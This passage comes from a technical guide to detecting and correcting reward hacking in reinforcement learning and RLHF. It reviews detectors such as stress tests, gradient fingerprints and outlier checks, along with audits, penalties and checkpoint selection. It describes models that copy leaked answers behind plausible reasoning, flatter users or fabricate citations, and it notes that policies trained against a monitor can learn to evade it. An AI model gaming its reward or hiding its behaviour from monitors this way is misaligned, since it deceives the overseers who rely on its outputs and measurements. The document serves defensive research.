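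In the pandemic example, the unknown policy was much more likely than the trusted one to raise restrictions. Swapping its probabilities for raising and lowering restrictions, so that it lowers them 70% of the time, leaves both distances unchanged. The original and swapped policies therefore get the same anomaly score, even though one may be a clear improvement on the trusted policy and the other a disaster.

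The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a better policy has to act differently somewhere. As RL improves the policy, a distance-based alarm therefore becomes more likely to go off falsely. A team can reduce these false alarms by having people check a recent checkpoint and adopting it as the new trusted policy, but each check requires observing the true objective.

Another difficulty is that the detector compares the policies in situations that the unknown policy created. A trusted policy that always merges may never have encountered a car stopped on the ramp, so its choice of action there may provide little information for the comparison.

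Distance can also miss harm, for the same reason that KL divergence can. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives the example of a policy that starts flattering users while its overall distribution barely changes.

### Changing the format of an answer

Instead of comparing policies, a team can test whether the judge is rewarding the right features of an output. In Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, the test edits a response and looks at how the judge's score changes. Five versions keep the content but change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. Another five keep the format but paraphrase or condense the text. Let Δf be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and Δc the original score minus the average score of the reworded ones. The test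 statistic is

G = Δf / (Δf + Δc + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a response scores 8.2, its reformatted versions average 7.0 and its reworded versions average 7.8. Then Δf is 1.2, Δc is 0.4 and G is 0.75. The researchers flag responses with a G above 0.6, a threshold they chose using human labels.

The formula fails when rewording raises the score. In one of the paper's examples, the response has a Δf of 0.31 and a Δc of −0.12, so G is about 1.6, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. That response still exceeds the threshold. If Δc had been −0.40, G would have been negative and the response would have passed, even though its score depended just as much on format.

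Δc may also reveal little about content. Automatic checks reject any edited or reworded version whose meaning has changed too much. A version that passes has nearly the same content as the original, so Δc mostly measures how sensitive the judge is to wording.

Akter and colleagues tested the method on summaries, instruction following, refusals of unsafe requests and long answers with citations. They trained Llama 3 models of two sizes, using two training methods and two judges, and sampled outputs at ten checkpoints in each of the 32 combinations. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs.

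The abstract gives a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. These are also the figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, and no other combination of task and judge in the main breakdown scored higher on either measure, so they can't also be the average. Other tables in the paper give overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%, which fit the breakdown much better.

Even these lower figures are for three detectors combined: the stress test, one that tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowers the F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, so it helps, but most of the performance does not depend on it.

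### The three-checkpoint warning

The paper's most attractive claim is that its detectors can warn a median of three checkpoints before people notice a decline, defined as the policy winning fewer than half of its human comparisons. But the results behind this claim come from the detector that tracks the judge's correlation with human ratings. With GPT-4 as judge, that correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector gave a warning at the fourth. With a Llama judge, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the warning came at the third.

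Calculating this correlation requires new human ratings at each checkpoint. A team with those ratings already has a reference metric and could apply an ordinary alarm rule. The warnings at checkpoints 3 and 4 are also hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which sets aside the first five checkpoints for calibration, using 100 human-rated samples, and allows no alarms before the sixth.

The stress test alone is useful mainly against exploits that depend on format, of which it caught 76%. Akter and colleagues also built 450 examples of other exploits. The stress test caught 14% of confident false claims, 12% of flattering agreement and 18% of fabricated citations, while the correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these. A policy that fabricates citations will do so in bullet points or in prose, so changing the format makes little difference to the score.

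The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes from games, robot simulations and other RL environments. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward directly with the true reward, and removing either one lowered the F1 score more than removing any of the other four. The results therefore don't show what a team can do without the true objective.

### Fingerprints from gradients

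A language model trained on mathematics or code often writes out its reasoning before its answer. If the prompt accidentally reveals the answer, the model can copy it and still produce plausible-looking reasoning, so the exploit is hard to detect by reading that reasoning. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for traces of the exploit in the model's parameters, using a method they call GRIFT.

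The method uses the gradient of each response, which is the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters to make that response more likely. The idea is that copied answers and honestly derived ones would move the parameters in different directions, even if their text looks similar.

Calculating a gradient for the whole model would take too long, so GRIFT adds a small set of extra parameters to each of the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most. It then compresses the gradient with respect to these parameters to 1,024 numbers and scales the result to a standard length to get the response's fingerprint.

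A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides all the fingerprints into two groups. Someone then reads the 16 responses closest to the centre of each group and decides which group contains more honest work. In the experiments, a strong language model played this part. If d₊ is the squared distance from a response's fingerprint to the centre of the honest group, and d₋ the squared distance to the centre of the other, the response's hacking score is

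S = exp(−d₋) / [exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋)].

A fingerprint halfway between the centres scores 0.5, and one closer to the hacking group scores higher.

The researchers used three sets of problems. For mathematics and code, they hid the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, which in mathematics was disguised as a problem number. They then replaced it with a wrong answer to see which responses depended on it. A response counted as a hack if it was right with the correct hint and wrong with the false one. The third set was multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn reward by guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

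On code and logic, GRIFT had F1 scores of around 0.8. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 0.6 on both. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.1 on code and 0.4 on logic. In mathematics, GRIFT's F1 started at 0.77 and fell to 0.16 by step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. GRIFT uses k-means, which tends to produce groups of similar size and so works poorly when one group is much larger than the other.

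The F1 scores depend on whether hacks or honest responses count as the positive class. If hacks are the positive class, a detector that called every response a hack would have scored about 0.96 at step 20 in mathematics. GRIFT's 0.16 makes more sense as a measure of how well it found the few honest responses left. Its 80% on logic, where the share of hacks reached 78%, could be either excellent or worse than flagging everything, depending on which class is positive.

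GRIFT needs only 32 inspected responses each time, but the inspector, a language model, can be badly wrong. On the coding problems, it classified 94–100% of the examples it read from the better group as honest, while the test with false hints put that group's honest share at only 55–59%. The inspector still identified the better group, because the other group's honest share was about 9%.

A more serious problem for monitoring is that k-means always produces two groups, and GRIFT always treats the less honest one as the hacking group. If a healthy policy solves some problems by algebra and others by trial and error, the groups may reflect only that difference. The team would need an additional rule, such as ignoring the split unless the inspector finds several clear hacks. GRIFT may also be too slow to use often. Its reported running time is 2.8 minutes per response, so fingerprinting 500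 responses would take almost a day.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

A team can also look for the unfamiliar outputs that cause extremal Goodhart. The reward model turns each response into a list of numbers before scoring it, and the team can check whether the numbers for new responses still fall in the same region as those for familiar ones.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this with a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. The detector takes responses from the initial policy and finds the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their representations, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new response with representation z, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance

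D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², measures how far a response's representation is from the average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose a representation has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A response that is 5 above average on the first number has a D² of 25, while a response that is 5 above average on the second has a D² of 1. If the representations follow a normal distribution, only 1% of the initial policy's responses will have a D² above 9.2 in two dimensions. The detector counts any response beyond the 1% limit as an outlier and reports the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, which is the share of outliers at each checkpoint.

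With 500 responses, the team should expect about five outliers from a policy that hasn't changed. Fifteen would be far more than chance would usually produce. If the normality assumption is wrong, the expected number may not be five, but the team can measure it on fresh responses from the initial policy without asking anyone to judge their quality.

In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to the initial ones. This makes the share of outliers more informative than a plain distance between policies, which would rise whether or not the policy was hacking. A much better policy could still produce outliers, though, and harmful answers can resemble normal ones. For example, if a reward model doesn't distinguish true medical claims from false ones, its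 representations of both may be almost the same.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of exploits instead of relying on outliers. One policy, the Hacker, learns to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model, and a separate network, the Auditor, learns to recognize the resulting responses from the reward model's internal representations. An Auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others, which suggests that some exploits share features. But the Auditor can learn only from the weaknesses the Hacker finds, and another policy may find different ones.

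*IR³* (2026) compares a trained model's responses with a baseline model's responses to the same prompts, and reconstructs a reward function that would explain the differences. It then breaks this function down into features and estimates how much each contributes to hacking. The reported precision is over 90%, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91. The precision would be lower in a run where hacks were rarer than in the test data.

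### How much observation is still necessary

None of these detectors can work without some information about the true objective. The policy that stops the merging car would be excellent if the city wanted high average velocity, but it is a failure because the city wants short commutes. The policy's actions, its gradients and any representation of its behaviour would be identical either way. A detector that uses only these would give the same score in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

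The outlier test comes closest to doing without such information, since a team can set its threshold using the initial policy alone. The threshold fixes how often the test flags familiar responses, but the evidence that unfamiliar responses are often bad comes from GPT-4's labels on other training runs. Akter and colleagues also tried a threshold that needs no labels, flagging responses whose G is above the 90th percentile of recent values. The F1 score was nearly unchanged, at 0.726. But this rule would flag about a tenth of responses even in a healthy run with stable scores.

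When specialists can grade only a few dozen responses, a detector can help them choose which ones. They should grade some flagged responses to estimate how many of the detector's alarms are justified, and a random sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many hacks it misses. If they find no hacks among 20 responses in the random sample, they can be 95% confident that hacks make up less than about 14% of the unflagged group. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 responses, again with no hacks.

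When measurements of the true objective are delayed rather than rare, the team can save each checkpoint's detector scores and compare them with the outcomes months later. The comparison comes too late to help the run that produced the scores, but it gives the next run a threshold based on real results. That threshold needs rechecking if the team changes the reward or the training method, or starts to train against the detector, because the next policy may then fail in a way that produces different detector scores.

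## What to do after an alarm

An alarm tells a team that the reference metric has fallen further than its rule allows, but not why. The team needs to find the cause before it changes the reward. A sensible order of work is:

1. Pause the run, or save its full state and let a copy continue.
2. Score the current checkpoint and an earlier, healthy one on fresh prompts.
3. Read outputs from before and after the fall side by side.
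4. Find out what the proxy rewards wrongly.
5. Return to a checkpoint from before the fault spread.
6. Repair the proxy and test the repair on saved outputs.
7. Resume training, with the old fault added to the regular checks.

Letting a copy of the run continue after an alarm uses more computing time than pausing, but loses no progress if the alarm is false. Pausing is safer when the policy can act outside a simulator, for example by sending emails or changing files. The saved state should include the optimizer's internal values and the position in the training data, or the resumed run will behave differently from the original.

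### Confirming the fall and its cause

An alarm tends to go off when the score is unusually low, and part of the drop may be bad luck. Repeating the evaluation on fresh prompts removes this effect. Both checkpoints should answer the same new prompts, and 400 to 750 are enough to confirm a five-point fall, according to the earlier estimates. If the difference disappears, the alarm was probably false.

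The team should also rerun the earlier checkpoint on the original prompts. If that checkpoint passed 60% of them last week and passes only 54% today, the policy can't have caused the drop, because its parameters haven't changed. Either the score is noisier than the team thought, or something in the evaluation has changed, such as the judge or the software that extracts answers.

| Cause | Proxy reward | What the team is likely to find |
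|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | Keeps rising | Newer outputs earn reward for something nobody wants |
| Unstable training | Usually falls or swings too | A sudden jump in KL divergence and garbled outputs |
| Broken evaluation | Unaffected | The earlier checkpoint now scores lower as well |
| Forgetting | Keeps rising | Trained tasks have improved, but tasks missing from training have got worse |

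Over-optimization and instability can occur together. The policy that learned to apologize to earn reward kept apologizing until its training run collapsed, so a team that sees a collapse should still read outputs from just before it.

Only over-optimization calls for a new proxy. Smaller updates may fix instability, and mixing the neglected tasks back into the training data may fix forgetting. A team that changes the reward in response to either problem risks damaging a proxy that was working.

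### Finding the fault and going back

To find the fault, readers can compare two answers to the same prompt, one from before the reference metric fell and one from after, without knowing which is which. The most useful prompts are those where the proxy reward rose most and the reference metric fell most. If readers notice that the newer answers contain more citations, for example, the team can delete the citations and score the answers again. If the proxy reward drops although readers think the answers are no worse, the proxy is rewarding citations that don't improve the answers.

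The team can then measure how often the fault appears in each saved checkpoint's answers. Suppose needless citations appear in 2% of answers at step 200, 10% at step 300 and 40% at step 500, while the reference metric peaks at step 400. Real improvements kept the metric rising until step 400 even though the fault was becoming more common, so step 200 may be a better place to restart than the peak.

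Continuing to train the damaged policy can fail even with a new reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a 410-million-parameter language model through four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human judges.

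Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable method. When each round started from the previous round's final policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of two policies' parameters gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the most badly over-optimized runs. The experiment didn't test restarting from a healthy checkpoint in the middle of a round, which would keep more of the earlier training.

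### Retraining the reward model

A narrow fault may need only a small fix, like the style check that stopped the phone agent from sending tangled code. If a learned reward model is wrong in many ways, the team can collect human comparisons of the outputs it scored too highly and use them to train a new one.

Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate how much repeated retraining should help. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and the team retrains the reward model so that each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k. Each round then contributes

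(d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)],

and k such rounds add up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final gold score. With the earlier illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.3, the formula gives a final gold score of 2.03 for a policy that travels a distance of 20 in one round, 6.18 if it covers the same distance in two rounds, and 10.34 if it does so in four.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. It also implies that the height of the peak grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail when rounds become too short, but they don't know at what length that happens. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce any harm that term captures, such as selection for noise.

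In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, retraining helped a lot at first. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence for every method of combining data or reward models that they tested from a fresh start. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

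These results don't test the formula directly. The most successful policies restarted from the original policy each round, so their distances didn't accumulate across rounds. The policies that continued from one round to the next went well past the peak instead of stopping after a short distance. A team that wants the benefit Gao and colleagues predict would need to stop each round early.

Each round produced comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Reward models trained on all the comparisons so far did better than those trained only on the newest round, or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. Averaging the successive reward models' scores or parameters was no better than using the latest model, at least with reward models of 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, combining scores did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

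A smaller gap between the average proxy and gold scores can also hide remaining faults. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. A team testing a new reward model should therefore check the highest-scoring outputs as well as the average.

### Staying close to a base policy

If the team can't find the fault, or finds too many to fix, it can limit how far the policy moves from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model before RL. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out when this protects the true objective. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation c with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

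This definition of reward hacking is stricter than the test for over-optimization used here. A policy that gained ten points and then lost four is over-optimized, but it wouldn't count as reward hacking because it is still better than its base policy. A good alarm should go off well before a policy meets this definition.

Let μ(s, a) be how often the new policy takes action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less, and let μ₀(s, a) be the same frequency for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

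χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c) · [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the base policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The theorem requires that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4. The square-root term in the bound is then 1.2, so the true reward must have improved by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.7 but χ² to 9, the bound falls to −0.13. The true reward may still have improved, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. If the correlation were 0.9, the further-trained policy would be guaranteed a gain of at least 0.44.

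The usual KL penalty in RLHF is less strict than a χ² penalty about behaviour that was rare under the base policy. Suppose human drivers stop on the ramp 1% of the time. If a new policy stops 20% of the time, the KL divergence for the choice of whether to stop is 0.43 and χ² is 3.6. At 50%, the KL divergence is 1.6 and χ² is 24.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to changes in the policy's actions or in the situations those actions lead to. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the insulin task, the true objective is the patient's health, while the proxy rewards lower spending on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions similar to the base policy's, but glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in how often each situation occurs would catch this. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two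 penalties are the same.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
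| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not reported |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. But in the pandemic task it achieved only about a ninth of the improvement of training on the true reward, because a policy that has to stay near a mediocre base policy can't improve much. These results also use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A team would need its reference metric to choose that strength, and some measurements of the true objective to estimate c.

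Stopping early can work as well as adding a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Auditing a sample of outputs

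A verifier that accepts wrong answers is a different problem, because it gives right and wrong answers the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training records alone can't reveal such errors, because the records would be identical whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. The detectors described earlier need some information about the true objective for the same reason. Here that information can come from knowledge of the task or from an audit, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct.

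The researchers tested audits on a small artificial task. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing them, such as 1 → 12 and 2 → 21. For 121122, the correct answer is 122112122121. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten contain an error, so a policy that copies the hint gets full reward for a wrong answer.

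They first trained a language model with 500 million parameters on examples of correct answers, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of RL, with eight answers to each of two prompts per round, 320 in all. With ordinary training, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Their repair, projected audit correction, uses the audits to estimate h, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common. Moving the parameters the opposite way reduces the errors, but it may also make correct answers less common, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore also estimates g, the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and removes the part of h that lies along it:

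v = h − [(g · h) / ‖g‖²] g.

It then subtracts a multiple of v from each training update. To a first approximation, this step does not change the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the verifier accepts every correct answer, any reduction in accepted errors must come with an equal increase in correct answers. When the team audits only a quarter of accepted answers, it counts each error it finds four times.

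| Method | Average audits per run | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0 | 2.2% |
| Correction, all accepted answers audited | 293 | 97.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% |

Subtracting all of h gave slightly higher final figures of 98.4% and 96.1%. The projected version learned faster when every accepted answer was audited, with 85.0% correct after five rounds compared with 65.6%, but these figures come from only eight prompts. The simpler correction may be good enough for a run of ordinary length.

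The task suited audits in several ways. The model had already seen correct solutions, so RL mainly had to shift it from one known behaviour to another. The audits were never wrong, and the verifier never rejected a correct answer, unlike the faulty coding tests described earlier. Auditing may also take much more work on other tasks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the verifier graded about a million answers, and auditing a quarter of them would take 250,000 expert judgments. A lower audit rate would require fewer judgments but give noisier estimates of h.

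### Training on the reference metric

Audits use a measurement of correctness to change the policy. Adding the whole reference metric to the reward might remove the fault at once, but training would then reward the policy for raising that metric by any available means, so the metric would become another proxy.

The case for adding the monitored metric to the training reward is strongest when it measures the true objective almost exactly and takes little compute. Holding it back then means training on a worse signal for no good reason. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic task, policies trained on the true reward scored −2.65, while policies trained with the various penalties scored between −10.2 and −12.3. A team whose tests check everything it cares about should probably train on those tests.

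Most reference metrics aren't good enough to use as the reward. In the language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The large model's scores clearly showed that the unpenalized policy had got worse, but the researchers didn't train a policy on that model because they had found that it could be hacked with enough optimization.

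Adding the metric to the reward also weakens the alarm. Suppose a panel of judges overrates confident answers. While the panel is only monitoring, it may still give low accuracy scores to a policy that becomes overconfident for other reasons. Once the policy trains on the panel's scores, it may learn to sound confident because that raises them. The reward and the panel's scores then rise together, and the team needs a third measurement to see the problem. Holding back some of the panel's scores from training doesn't help much, because they contain the same bias.

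The same concern applies to detectors of reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that training against a detector can teach a policy to avoid detection.

OpenAI gave an example of separation in September 2026, when it stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) during RL. Because the graders can't reward reasoning for looking good, the reasoning remains more useful as separate evidence about what the model is doing. The separation isn't complete, because rewards for the answer still change the network that writes the reasoning.

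If the team has a second independent metric, it can add its current monitoring metric to the reward and monitor with the second. If it has only one, it will usually do better to use that metric to find the fault and then fix only that fault. For example, if the team learns from the metric that needless citations are a problem, it can remove the reward for them. This puts far less pressure on the metric than optimizing its score at every step.

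### Resuming the run

Before resuming, the team should test the repaired proxy on the saved pairs of answers from before and after the fall. Suppose readers preferred the earlier answer in 160 of 200 pairs, and the old proxy scored it higher in only 30. The repaired proxy should give the higher score to the readers' choice in most pairs, including some the team did not use in the repair. It should still reward the real improvements in the later answers, or the new run will lose them.

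The proxy's scores may now be on a different scale, so the team should rescore old checkpoints before comparing the new curve with the old one. It should also keep counting the old fault at every evaluation, even if the repair seems to have removed it. If the count rises again, the team can detect that the repair has failed before the damage is large enough to lower the reference metric.

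## Choosing checkpoints, hyperparameters and runs

After training, a team still has to decide which policy to keep. It may have twenty checkpoints from each of five runs with different hyperparameters. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward adds optimization pressure on the proxy, even though it doesn't change any policy's parameters. This is the easiest way to choose, because the training software has already recorded the proxy reward.

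### Selection as optimization

Selection alone can over-optimize a proxy, as in best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores for best-of-n and for RL. The curves looked similar, though RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold and later reached a higher gold peak.

Choosing among policies works the same way. The earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives 2.05 for picking the best of 20 policies. That is far below 106, the divergence at which the gold score peaked in the earlier worked example. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures a change in which policy the team keeps and the second measures a change in what a policy writes.

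Picking from 20 candidates is only mild optimization by itself, but it does harm because training has already pushed the candidates toward higher proxy scores. In the worked example, the proxy score rose throughout the run, so a team selecting by proxy would keep the last checkpoint, which had a gold score of 0.01. Selecting by gold score would instead keep the checkpoint at the peak, which scored 3.09.

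Choosing hyperparameters by a proxy carries the same risk. In Pan and colleagues' highway-merging simulation, a team that chose its network size by average velocity, the proxy, would have picked one of the larger policies, which stop the merging car on the ramp.

### A selection procedure

A safer procedure uses the reference metric to choose and a separate set of prompts to report the result:

1. List the candidates before looking at any of their reference scores.
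2. Score every candidate with the reference metric on the same prompts, the selection set.
3. Discard any candidate that falls below a minimum score for a serious harm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest reference score among the rest.
5. Score that candidate on a final test set, which nobody has used for any earlier choice, and report the result.

The minimum scores matter because an average can hide a serious harm. In the invented example below, a team training a policy to answer medical questions requires at least 95% of drug doses to be correct.

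| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | Reference score | Correct doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | 0.52 | 61 | 97% |
| Step 300 | 0.60 | 66 | 96% |
| Step 400 | 0.67 | 68 | 91% |
| Step 500 | 0.74 | 63 | 88% |

The proxy reward is highest at step 500 and the reference score is highest at step 400, but neither checkpoint meets the minimum, so the team keeps step 300. If only 5% of the prompts are about doses, the drop from 96% to 91% between steps 300 and 400 lowers the average by just a quarter of a point, which improvements on other prompts easily outweigh.

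A minimum score must be tested on enough prompts to be reliable. A checkpoint that really gets 93% of doses right will still score 95% or more on 100 dose questions about 29% of the time. With twenty such checkpoints, a few will probably pass by luck. The team should therefore check the minimum again on the final test set, and decide beforehand what to do if the winner fails. Keeping the previous policy is a safe default. Testing the runner-up on the same prompts would turn the final test set into a second selection set.

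### Why the winner's score is too high

The selected candidate's score on the selection set overstates its quality, because it was chosen partly for its luck. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, as with 500 prompts and a 60% pass rate. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 4.1 points too high on average.

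| Candidates | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, but even going from one candidate to five matters if the team is looking for improvements of two or three points.

Giving every checkpoint the same prompts removes some of the noise from the comparison. Wang's rule of thumb is that a paired difference has about the same error as a single score, which implies that the checkpoints share half the variance. By chance alone, the best of twenty would then score about 2.9 points above the average instead of 4.1.

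Selection is still worthwhile when the candidates' true scores differ enough. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and the measurement error has one of 2.2, the highest-scoring of twenty candidates will measure about 9.2 points above the average, and its true score will be about 7.3 points above it. The gap is regressional Goodhart again. It makes the team's report overstate the gain, though most of the gain is real.

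A final test set removes the overstatement because the winner's luck on the selection set doesn't carry over to new prompts. A score on 500 new prompts still has an error of 2.2 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

More seriously, the search can end with a worse candidate than one it had already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. They define it as the true error of the current choice minus the lowest true error of any choice the search has made so far. To compare tasks, they divide it by the largest improvement the search had achieved. If the first setting had an error of 20%, a later choice had 15%, and the final choice has 17%, the search has lost two of the five points it gained, or 40%. A value above 100% means the final choice is worse than the first setting tried.

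Schneider and colleagues reanalysed records from seven large collections of hyperparameter searches in supervised learning. They left out the 38.5% of searches that improved the true score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the remaining searches, about 60% had no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a worse true score than they started with. One collection had almost no overtuning, but in two others it affected more than half of the searches.

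These searches used validation data that measured the same thing as the final test, so all the damage came from noise. A team that selects by a flawed proxy faces both the same noise and the proxy's errors.

Setting data aside for selection also leaves less for other uses. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque that tuned models on 118 datasets and found that holding out an additional selection set made the final models worse, presumably for this reason. This is usually a smaller problem for RL teams, since a few hundred prompts are a small part of a training set with thousands. Lévesque got better results by choosing the setting that a statistical model predicted to be best, rather than the one with the best single score. A team choosing a checkpoint could similarly average each checkpoint's score with its neighbours', which makes it less likely to choose an isolated lucky peak.

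### How reuse wears out a selection set

The calculation for twenty checkpoints assumes the team lists its candidates before measuring them and measures them once. In practice, a team looks at the scores, changes the learning rate or the reward, trains again and measures the new policy on the same prompts. Each choice then depends on earlier results from those prompts, so the selection set gradually stops being independent evidence.

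Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly this can happen. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time.

Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those with a large enough correlation of the same sign in the holdout set. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on both sets. Every attribute that passed the holdout check by luck made the classifier fit that particular set a little better, even though checking each attribute this way seems like good practice. A team does much the same thing when it keeps each small change to its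 training settings that raises the selection score.

The researchers' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn about the holdout set. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can only ask about the holdout set through a program, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the threshold, report the training score.
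3. Otherwise, report the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the training scores match the holdout scores, the analyst learns little more than that they match. With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-toss experiment, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to four points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

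For an RL team, the two sets would be an open set of prompts and a guarded one, both scored with the reference metric. Comparing the proxy reward on one with the reference metric on the other wouldn't work, because the two measure different things. Their scores could differ at every query, which would soon use up the budget.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most teams have. The table gives the number of prompts needed to be 95% sure that the scores of 100 candidates are all within five points of their true values. The first two rows follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 can be far from its expected value. The second row also uses SparseValidate, a method from the same paper. With this method, the analyst learns only whether each candidate passes a check.

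| How the team uses the guarded set | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| It fixes all 100 candidates in advance | About 1,700 |
| It chooses candidates as it goes, sees only pass or fail, and stops after three failures | About 4,100 |
| It chooses candidates as it goes and uses Thresholdout with a budget of three | About 17 million |

The last figure comes from the constants in the proof of Thresholdout's guarantee. Dwork and colleagues say that these constants aren't meant for direct use, and their own experiment used much looser settings. Still, the comparison suggests that listing candidates in advance, or seeing only pass or fail, protects a team with a few thousand prompts more than a sophisticated way of reporting scores does.

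None of these methods helps if the reference metric itself is wrong, because a policy that exploits the judge's errors on the prompts used for selection will usually exploit them on the held-out prompts too.

### What public competitions show

Many people have reused evaluation data heavily without the damage that the coin-toss experiment would suggest. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants can submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a private leaderboard, which uses different data, decides the final ranking. If contestants were overfitting to the public data, their scores should drop on the private data.

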